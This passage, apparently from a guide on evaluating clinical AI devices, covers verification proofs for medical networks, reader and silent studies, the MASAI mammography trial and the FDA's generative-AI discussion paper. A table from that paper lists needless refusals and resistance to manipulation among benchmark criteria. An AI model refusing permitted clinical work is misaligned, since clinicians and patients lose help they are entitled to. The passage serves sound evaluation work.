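The noisy copies form a cloud around the original X-ray, and altering the X-ray moves the cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the inputs that get the top answer from all others, and the cloud moves straight towards it. If 99% of the cloud starts on the top answer's side, its centre is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the centre must move 2.33 × 0.25, or about 0.58, to reach the boundary, where the top answer loses its majority.

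The exact value of p is unknown, so the developer estimates it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical, although it covers every change within the radius.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. Noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full brightness range could easily hide a thin rim of air beside a lung. The developer therefore could not assume that the smoothed model's sensitivity is still 94%, and would have to measure it again. Less noise would preserve more detail but shrink the guaranteed radius.

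### Pixel changes and clinical hazards

A radius of 0.58 is small for a medical image. On an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a change of this size could be 0.58 in a single pixel or 0.0026 in every pixel, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. A chest drain 3 pixels wide and 100 long that brightens the image by 0.2 produces a change of 3.5, six times the radius.

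The main objection to proofs about image networks is that, apart from deliberate attacks, tiny changes to pixels seldom harm patients. The pneumothorax device failed because it missed untreated patients, which no proof about small pixel changes would have revealed. A network that relies on the chest drain might even be easier to certify, since small changes don't hide a bright tube. The proof also takes the network's original answer as given, so if the device misses a collapsed lung, the proof would show only that it also misses it in every slightly altered copy of the image.

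Ashmore and colleagues say proved properties, like tests, should be meaningful in the setting where the model will be used. For a self-driving car, for example, they consider robustness to changes in the weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast.

A team could write some better properties for X-rays, such as that no overall brightness between 90% and 110% of the original changes the flag. A star set describes this range with a single direction, the image itself, so only one quantity varies, although individual pixels may change by much more than the smoothing radius allows. Tilt is harder to describe because rotation mixes neighbouring pixels. Each proof covers only one X-ray and its variants, so even after proving a property for 300 test X-rays, the team needs sampling statistics to estimate whether it will hold for the next patient's X-ray.

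*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) extended star sets to networks that classify images, with both exact and approximate versions. Tumlin and colleagues say exact analysis fails for segmentation networks, which label every pixel (for example, as lung or not lung), because they have too many outputs. They instead offer a statistical guarantee and list lung X-rays among its uses.

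Their method fits a simpler model to the network and measures its errors on random inputs to build a set of likely outputs. With 9,230 inputs per property, they can state with 99.9% confidence that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in that set. They demonstrated this on three properties of an object detector, each taking about two minutes. The guarantee could still hold if 1 input in 2,000 produced a dangerous output. The guarantee is closer to an accuracy test than to a proof, and it depends on sampling inputs that resemble those in use.

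### Measurement noise in a leukaemia test

Small changes have a clearer meaning when the inputs are laboratory measurements. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) studies a network that distinguishes two types of acute leukaemia from the activity of five genes. The network has 20 hidden units and was trained on 38 samples. It classified 32 of 34 test samples correctly.

Researchers used a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach, to test a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia. They began with large errors in the measurements and reduced them until the checker found no combination that changed a correct answer. For all 32 samples, errors of up to 11% in each measurement left the diagnosis unchanged. Some samples tolerated errors of 50%. About 70% of the training samples belonged to one leukaemia type, and errors were more likely to make the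 network misclassify samples of the other type.

The check covered only whole-percentage errors, so the proof does not cover an error of 3.5%. Five measurements with 23 possible errors each make about 6.4 million combinations per sample, and an ordinary computer could have run this small network on all of them. A solver that treats the inputs as continuous would have given a stronger result.

With 32 samples, the team can be 95% confident only that the 11% tolerance holds for at least 91% of future patients like those the network classified correctly. To turn the 11% figure into a requirement, the team would also need to know how much the laboratory's repeated measurements vary.

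### Does more insulin lower the predicted glucose?

A meaningful property is easier to write when physiology determines the direction of an effect. An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose, predicts how it will change and doses insulin accordingly. If nothing else changes, more insulin should lower the predicted glucose. A model that learned the reverse could lead the device to give insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

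Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) checked this in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*. They trained three small networks on trial data from people with type 1 diabetes. Each network receives seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past half hour and predicts glucose an hour ahead. The first has an ordinary structure. The second processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. The third does the same, but training also restricts the signs of its weights so that insulin can only lower the prediction.

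To check the rule, the researchers gave two copies of a network the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. They used mixed-integer programming to find the largest possible value of the second prediction minus the first. A positive value breaks the rule. They limited glucose to between 40 and 400 mg/dL, its change to at most 25 mg/dL every five minutes, and the dose under test to at most 5 units.

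| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Insulin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 63% | Broken |
| Separate first layer | 47 | 62% | Broken, by about 25 mg/dL for 0.1 units |
| Separate first layer, restricted weights | 46 | 61% | Proved |
| Repeating the last reading | 56 | 58% | Not tested |

The accuracy figures do not show the difference. The first counterexample was unconvincing because its glucose readings zigzagged, which patients' readings seldom do. Kushner and colleagues therefore repeated the search with 10,800 glucose sequences from the trial and found violations of nearly the same size. In one, the readings fell from 81 to 43, and raising a past dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the prediction from 181 to 208. The final drop, from 72 to 43 in five minutes, may have been a sensor error, but a device in use could receive the same reading.

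The researchers suggest that the networks learned this pattern from meals. Patients take insulin before eating, and their glucose then rises because of the food, which the networks don't receive as an input. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers excluded periods with a recorded meal between the inputs and the prediction, though unrecorded meals might still explain the pattern.

The proof for the third network follows from its design. Every path from an insulin input to the output multiplies the dose by a negative number or zero, so a larger dose can never raise the prediction. This design reduced the share of predictions accurate to within 20% by two percentage points. A network that ignored insulin would also satisfy the rule, so developers should add a second requirement, such as a minimum fall in the prediction for each extra unit of insulin.

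*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes similar work with 30 simulated patients. The researchers checked one requirement on their glucose network by testing and eight others by proof. They kept each hidden layer to eight units because larger networks are harder to verify.

### A dosing limit for treatment of any length

Sirman and colleagues set out to prove that their network for dosing vancomycin never lets the drug's concentration exceed a safe limit over a whole course of treatment. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure at low ones. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

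Tools that follow a network and a model of the patient step by step accumulate approximation errors, so they can't cover an unlimited period. Sirman and colleagues divided the problem in two and used Marabou for the part that concerns a single dose. Marabou checks that the current concentration plus the highest concentration the new dose can add does not exceed the limit. If the limit is 20 and the current level is 12, the dose may add at most 8. The check covers every combination of inputs within stated ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg.

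The second part uses Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Doses are far enough apart that the effect of earlier ones is falling when the next is given. If the concentration is below the limit at that moment and the new dose fits within the remaining margin, the concentration stays below the limit until the following dose. The same reasoning applies to every later dose, however many the patient receives.

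This property addresses a hazard that doctors care about, which answers the objection about pixels. It still leaves several gaps:

- The proof says nothing about doses that are too low. A network that recommended almost no drug would pass, and the researchers did not evaluate how well theirs treats patients.
- The patient model assumes a drug taken by mouth, whereas doctors normally give vancomycin for severe infections into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
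- The proof uses fixed values for how quickly the patient absorbs and clears the drug. A patient whose kidneys begin to fail clears it more slowly.

The published theorem also omits any drug already in the blood when treatment began, because its total counts only the doses the network gave. Suppose the limit is 20, the patient starts at 10 and the first dose adds 10. If half of each remains at the second dose, the true level is 10, but the formula gives 5 and so allows another 15, which would raise the true level to 25. Using the measured level for each decision would fix this. The proof assistant could not have detected the problem, because the theorem is true as written.

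### Decision trees

Many models for tabular clinical data are ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests. Their outputs change only at the thresholds in the trees, so checking a finite number of cases covers every possible input. Suppose one tree adds 0.1 to a patient's risk score if blood lactate is below 2 and 0.5 otherwise, and another adds 0.3 below 4 and 0.2 otherwise. The total is 0.4 below 2, 0.8 from 2 up to 4, and 0.7 from 4 upwards. Checking these three cases shows that the score falls when lactate reaches 4, which breaks a rule that higher lactate must not lower the risk score.

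With many inputs and hundreds of trees, there can again be too many combinations to list. Ashmore and colleagues' guidance refers to a method for random forests that John Törnblom and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani published in 2018. A developer can also prevent this kind of violation during training, since common software for building such ensembles can force the score to rise or stay level as a chosen input rises. The rules that Wu and colleagues tested on 61 heart patients are suitable candidates, once clinicians confirm that they are medically true.

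### What the proof takes for granted

Engineers have used proofs on ordinary software for decades. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a white paper written partly by a company that sells verification, cites the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro. Their developers report no faults in the proved software since 1998. The paper recommends the same methods for the code in artificial organs and describes them as "leaving nothing to chance". A quality specialist who contributed to it cautions that a proof is only as meaningful as the requirements and the system model it is based on.

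The mathematics used to verify train-control software also works on learned models, but learned models lack the complete description of correct behaviour that train-control software has. The glucose and dosing proofs each cover one rule that a good model should obey. The patient model is also an approximation, and no proof about the network can show that the patient model is accurate.

The verification program may contain bugs too. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one of its problem sets is designed to test the verifiers for bugs. In the vancomycin work, Marabou's result is an assumption in the Rocq proof because the software connecting the two programs doesn't supply a proof that Rocq could check. Checking the result with a second, independent solver would reduce the risk of an undetected error.

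A proof about the original network also may not hold after the network is converted to run on a device. Tumlin and colleagues calculated whether rounding errors in the weights could change how a network classifies handwritten digits. They tested one layer at a time, with errors as large as those from 8-bit storage. For one layer, their method proved that the classification could not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method. The remaining images were undecided. The calculation covers rounded weights but not the rounded arithmetic that an 8-bit device also performs, so the developer still has to compare the original and converted networks on real inputs.

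Malhotra and colleagues recommend keeping a register of the assumptions behind each proof and monitoring the unproved ones while the device is in use. For the vancomycin network, the register would include the accuracy of the concentration measurement, the 12-hour interval and the patient's clearance rate. A nurse can delay a dose and the patient's kidneys can fail within a day, so each assumption needs a check and a safe response if it no longer holds.

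## Testing the model with clinicians and patients

A dosing network whose doses provably stay within a safe limit helps a patient only if a doctor sees its advice in time and responds sensibly. The same is true of a correct flag on an X-ray. If the pneumothorax device flags a collapsed lung at 3 a.m. and no radiologist starts work until 7, the X-ray moves to the front of the queue but goes unread for at least four hours.

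Clinicians may also overrule a model that is right. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's breast-screening model found 54% of cancers on mammograms from 115,973 women, while the first human reader found 44%. (Both figures are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later.) *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion study in which pairs of readers settled disputed cases and could see the model's output. They overruled the model on 93 cancers it had correctly identified. Overall, one reader plus the model did about as well as two readers, with 46% fewer readings.

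A system that scores well in tests can also be less useful in practice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical issues with 95% accuracy in the lab but gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers used them. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on old records but made patients' outcomes worse in use. Ngwu therefore argues for evaluating the complete intervention, including who receives the output, what they do next and what happens to the patient.

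The table lists five study designs, starting with those in which the output cannot affect a patient. The sizes are for the pneumothorax device.

| Design | Question | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Does the installed device work on today's patients? | One week for the flag rate, 390 untreated cases for sensitivity |
| Reader study | Do clinicians read better with the output? | 20 readers and 200 cases |
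| Simulation | Do clinicians notice bad advice? | 60 clinicians |
| Before-and-after study | Did care change when the device arrived? | 250 untreated patients in each period |
| Randomised trial | Did the device cause the change? | 250 per group for waiting time, 9,400 for serious harm |

### Silent running

In silent running, the hospital connects the finished device to its live systems and records the output where clinicians can't see it. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had shifted. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent data. A team that corrects a model this way needs fresh data for the final test.

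Google's mammography model ran silently at 12 British screening sites on 9,266 cases. The images differed enough from older ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A silent run can reveal such a shift before anyone has labelled a case. The pneumothorax device should flag about 409 of 3,500 X-rays in a week, and that count would rarely vary by more than 40 by chance. If it flags 500, the patients, the machines or the file handling have probably changed.

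Hiding the output also prevents self-fulfilling predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored a model's predictions of how long 1,052 admissions would last without showing them to staff. If staff had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned the discharge for the fifth day.

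A silent run does not show how clinicians would respond. The device may also flag a large collapsed lung on a scan that nobody will read for three hours, so the team has to decide beforehand whether anyone may alert clinicians, and then count the cases where someone did. Hospitals have little guidance on this. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of silent trials found huge variation in how researchers run them.

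### Reader studies

In a reader study, several clinicians read the same cases with and without the model, usually weeks apart so that they forget the images. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study in which a mammography model raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time.

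The number of readings makes such a study look more precise than it is. Say ten radiologists each read 100 X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, mixed with healthy ones, and their average sensitivity rises from 80% to 85% with the device. Treating the 1,000 pairs of readings as independent might give a 95% interval for the gain of 2 to 8 points. That interval would be too narrow because the readings are not independent. A radiologist who ignores the device does so on all 100 X-rays, and all ten radiologists will spot an obvious collapse.

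Multi-reader multi-case analysis allows for both. With r readers and c cases, the variance of the average gain is

R/r + C/c + E/(r × c)

where R measures how much the gain differs between readers, C how much it differs between cases, and E the variation left over. If R is 0.0036, C is 0.04 and E is 0.16, the variance is 0.00036 + 0.0004 + 0.00016 = 0.00092. The standard error is the square root of that, 3 points, so the interval runs from −1 to 11 points and the study hasn't shown a benefit.

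With ten readers, the margin can't fall below 3.7 points either way, however many X-ray cases they read. Twenty readers and 200 cases would give an interval of 1 to 9 points, though exact methods widen the interval a little when there are few readers. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, had nine ophthalmologists read 1,804 images each, so differences between the doctors probably limited the precision more than the number of images did.

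There are two standard ways to estimate these quantities when the result is an AUC. In 1992, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz proposed leaving out one case at a time, recording how each reader's AUC changes, and splitting the variation into its sources. Obuchowski and Rockette's 1995 method uses the readers' AUCs directly and estimates how strongly their errors on shared cases are correlated.

Clinicians may also read differently in a study, where disease is common and no patient depends on the answer. *ESR Essentials* cites a review in which mammography models clearly beat human readers in reader studies (AUC 0.87 against 0.81) but only matched the decisions radiologists had originally made on consecutive screening patients. Comparing a model with study readers can therefore overstate its advantage. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that the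 British panel study reduced this problem by drawing 25,000 women at random from each of two centres. The developer had set the threshold on 10,000 other cases from each centre, and the researchers excluded those women.

### Measuring automation bias

An average gain in readers' accuracy can hide automation bias, because readers may improve when the model is right and get worse when it is wrong. To measure the bias, a study has to include wrong outputs and compare readings of the same X-ray with and without them. The researchers should insert the errors at random. If they use only X-rays the model misread, and show those only with the model's output, they can't tell whether readers erred because they trusted the model or because the image was hard to read.

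For example, radiologists might find 80% of collapsed lungs unaided, 90% when the device correctly flags the X-ray, and 65% when the researchers have removed the flag, which is 15 percentage points lower than unaided. If the device's sensitivity is 94%, the radiologists would find 88.5% overall. They would do worse than unaided only if its sensitivity were below 60%. This assumes that the X-rays the device misses are as easy to read as those it catches, but they are probably harder.

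A study that plants too many errors will underestimate the bias in ordinary use, because readers who find that half the flags are wrong will stop trusting them.

Hagiwara and colleagues list both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, as hazards. Algorithm aversion may partly explain why the panels overruled the model on 93 cancers, although most of these were hard to see and the panels also removed many of the model's false alarms.

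For doses, researchers can use a continuous measure of influence:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans 0.20, sees advice of 0.40 and settles on 0.25, the advice has an influence of 0.25. An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Simulation lets researchers give doctors dangerous advice without putting anyone at risk. For the 2025 study, Festor and colleagues recruited 38 intensive-care doctors, most or all of them from one group of London hospitals. They ranged from junior doctors to consultants, and 21% had some experience of AI research. Each doctor entered a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher, and treated six patients with sepsis.

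For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, much as in the AI Clinician's safety analysis. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The doctors knew only that the system had done well on past records and that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

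| Response | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor would stop it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | Not reported |
| Doctor asked for a senior opinion | 57% | 36% |

The doctors would therefore have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (17%) go ahead. The abstract reports a more reassuring figure, that 92% rejected unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who only asked for help and would not have stopped it. The doctors had asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, so some of the requests counted in the 92% may have had nothing to do with spotting a danger.

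Doctors changed their prescription after seeing the advice in 105 of the 228 trials. The measured influence of the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Eye-tracking worked for 19 of the doctors. They fixated on the screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but not significantly more often on the explanations or the patient's chart. This is evidence against relying on explanations to help doctors catch bad advice.

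Each doctor had two unsafe trials, and in one of them the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. The nurse persuaded two doctors, both junior, to accept advice they had meant to stop.

The true stopping rate on a ward could well be lower than 83%. In the study, the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and a third of the advice was bad. Someone also asked the doctors each time whether they would stop the dose, which nobody does on a ward. To show that doctors let through fewer than 5% of unsafe doses, a hospital would need about 60 doctors to face one unsafe dose each, and all of them to stop it.

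### Google's retinopathy system in Thai clinics

A simulation leaves out the building, the internet connection and the patient's journey home, all of which mattered when Google tested a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand. Nurses there photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to specialists, who could take ten weeks to reply. The system could in principle answer in ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics while a separate study measured the system's accuracy.

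The developers designed the system to reject poor images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow connections delayed uploads, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

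Rejecting blurred images helps avoid wrong answers, but at these clinics it also meant that patients were referred because their photographs were poor. An accuracy figure based only on the accepted images would not show this problem. The team then changed the protocol, without changing the model, so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images with the patient's records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

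*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites and found that the model remained accurate. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and specificity was about 95% for both. Interviews at 11 clinics revealed problems that the larger study's accuracy figures could not, although the interviews can't show how common each problem is.

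A before-and-after study measures such effects by comparing the months before a device is introduced with the months after. The pneumothorax team could measure how long untreated patients wait for a reading. The number of patients needed in each period is roughly 16 × (standard deviation/difference)². If waits have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the team needs about 250 patients in each period to detect a 15-minute reduction.

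A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the hospital hired another radiologist in the same month it introduced the device. The device may also change which patients are counted, since the later group will contain milder cases if the flags lead radiologists to notice small collapses they used to miss. Tracking a similar hospital without the device over the same months helps with the first problem, as does introducing the device at several hospitals in random order.

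### The MASAI mammography trial

Randomisation deals with most of these alternative explanations. The largest randomised trial of a learned model is the Swedish MASAI trial. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

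*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
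| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the trial narrowly met that test. It did not show a reduction, because the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group.

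The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Based on the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers found, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused illness, and finding them raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell these groups apart or show an effect on deaths.

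The reduction in work is clearer, since radiologists did 44% less reading. A non-inferior result is therefore valuable where radiologists are scarce. The trial supports that claim for Swedish screening with this reading rule.

Randomising individual patients would bias a trial of the pneumothorax device, a problem MASAI did not have. If a computer randomly activated the device for half the patients in one queue, their flagged X-rays would move ahead of the other half's. The control patients would wait longer than before, so the device would seem to save more time than it does. Randomising whole days avoids this, but needs more patients because those X-rayed on the same day have similar waits.

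The choice of outcome affects the size of the trial even more. A trial that measures waiting time needs about 250 untreated patients per group. If 1 in 200 suffers serious harm while waiting, a trial needs about 9,400 per group to show that the device halves that risk. Recruiting them would take five years at a hospital with ten such patients a day.

### How much evidence devices have had

Few authorised devices have been through anything like MASAI. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* records the strongest published evidence for products that analyse eye images. Among 15 of them, the counts are:

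- a randomised trial for one
- a study after deployment for one
- prospective studies in which the output could affect care for two
- prospective silent or observational studies for six
- only retrospective studies for four
- nothing published for one

Two of the 15 products had published evidence from after they went on sale. The audit covers one specialty and counts only peer-reviewed papers, so regulators may have seen more evidence. A prospective study may measure only accuracy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared a device's results with those of an expert reading centre. This is strong evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show that fewer patients lose their sight.

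*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat a model as an intervention meant to improve patients' outcomes and work backwards from that goal. It accepts that randomised trials are expensive, and recommends using silent trials and careful analysis of past records to decide which models to test in them.

The case for accepting retrospective evidence is strongest for low-risk devices. For example, a program that measures heart width on an X-ray replaces a ruler, and doctors already know how to use the measurement. Comparing the program's results with hand measurements on old X-rays tests nearly everything that could go wrong. A randomised trial would be expensive, and the manufacturer might replace the program before the trial ended.

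Deciding which devices are low-risk is difficult. The Thai system only gave nurses an earlier answer, but it still sent patients on needless journeys. Retrospective evidence seems sufficient when a device replaces a familiar measurement at the same point in the clinical workflow. If the device changes who gets seen, or when, somebody should observe it in use, though a before-and-after study may be enough. If it replaces a human reader, a randomised trial is needed where one is feasible, because missed cases may take months to appear and the hospital no longer has its usual way of finding them.

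### When the model changes during a trial

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a sequence of studies modelled on the phases of drug trials. Much of the drug-trial method can be used unchanged. Researchers can register the main outcome and the margin in advance, hide each patient's group from whoever judges the outcome, and include every randomised patient in the analysis. But a drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a model may change if its manufacturer updates it.

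MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists. That is probably an improvement, but the effect on workload depends on how many healthy women also score 10. A clinic that installs version 2.1 can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

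The simplest policy is to freeze the model until the trial ends. If a safety fix can't wait, the researchers should record the date, continue randomising so that each version has its own control group, and report the versions separately. Splitting the results reduces statistical power. If the pneumothorax trial planned 250 patients per group and the update came after 150, only 100 per group would remain to test the updated version, and the trial could reliably detect only a saving of at least about 24 minutes, instead of 15.

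## Testing systems that generate text

Some newer medical products generate text instead of a score. In 2026, the FDA granted Breakthrough designation to at least two programs that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The designation is meant to speed up development and review, and does not permit either company to sell its program. Such programs use generative AI, which usually builds text one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from a list of likely ones.

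Suppose the developer of the pneumothorax device builds a second product, which drafts a report on each of the hospital's 500 X-rays a day for a radiologist to correct and sign. For one patient, the product could correctly write "small left pneumothorax" or "thin rim of air at the top of the left lung". A program that compared drafts with a radiologist's report word by word would mark one of these as wrong. It would also rate "no pneumothorax" as close to "pneumothorax", although they mean opposite things. So somebody has to judge what each draft means.

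The same X-ray may also produce a different draft the next time, because most products choose among likely words partly at random. Test cases are also harder to choose when users type their own questions. A description of a patient that includes or omits each of 20 facts can take more than a million forms, even without changes in wording. A team can sample last month's X-rays, but last month's chatbot questions may be less representative, because people change what they ask as they learn what the chatbot can do. Finally, many manufacturers build on another company's general-purpose model, known as a foundation model, and an update to that model can change the product's answers.

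### The FDA's discussion paper

These problems led to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no policy changes, sets no expectations for evidence in future applications, and does not address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches discussed. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has since said the goal is formal guidance, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that this could take months or years.

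The FDA's discussion paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. It may give information without urging any action, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, lists the agency's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the second axis and advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high, although both only give information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the device does both alone.

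In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The agency would also assess realistic conversations from start to finish, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling a patient what to do.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is incomplete because the first axis leaves out how often the output is wrong. A report drafter that makes mistakes in 1% of its drafts would be placed at the same point as one that makes them in 20%. The axes can help decide how much evidence a device needs, but the evidence has to show whether the device is safe enough.

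The FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify, since no examiner tests a doctor on every case they might meet. It begins with benchmarking, or non-clinical tests that a team can run in large numbers. The paper proposes ten elements, and developers would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

| Group | Element | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Sending too few or too many patients to emergency care |
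| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, but also needless refusals |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence where the evidence is contested |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight, unit conversions, implausible values |
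| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, pressure on patients |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Noticing a tool's error, stopping for human approval |

The last row applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The law firm WSGR points out that the device under test is the finished product, not the foundation model alone. Instructions, reference documents, filters and screen design can change what the user sees, so a supplier's benchmark scores are weak evidence about a product built on its model.

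After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five approaches in order of increasing rigour:

- retrospective evaluation on real patients' data
- shadow deployment, which is another name for silent running
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary for every device. For outputs with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports. The two could be combined, with the panel as the reference standard that decides whether a draft is acceptable and the median clinician's performance as the limit. If the panel finds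 faults in 5% of a typical radiologist's reports, the developer could be required to show that it finds faults in fewer than 5% of the device's.

The agency also asks how large such studies should be. Once a panel has marked each draft as acceptable or not, the sample-size formula for sensitivity applies unchanged. If the limit on unacceptable drafts is 5% and the expected rate is 3%, a study needs about 810 drafts from different patients to have an 80% chance of passing.

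### Comments and missing requirements

The FDA received more than 500 comments in reply, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but says they give manufacturers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples. It fears that a small difference in how someone describes a device could lead to a large difference in regulation, and that manufacturers would then design around the boundaries. It also opposes treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it.

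The Chamber would drop the idea of "competency" and test each task the device is meant to perform. This is the better approach for a narrow product. Being able to identify every drug interaction does not make report-drafting software safer, and a good average score across ten elements could hide a failure on collapsed lungs. But a chatbot that accepts any question has no obvious limit to its tasks, so some sampling of general ability seems unavoidable.

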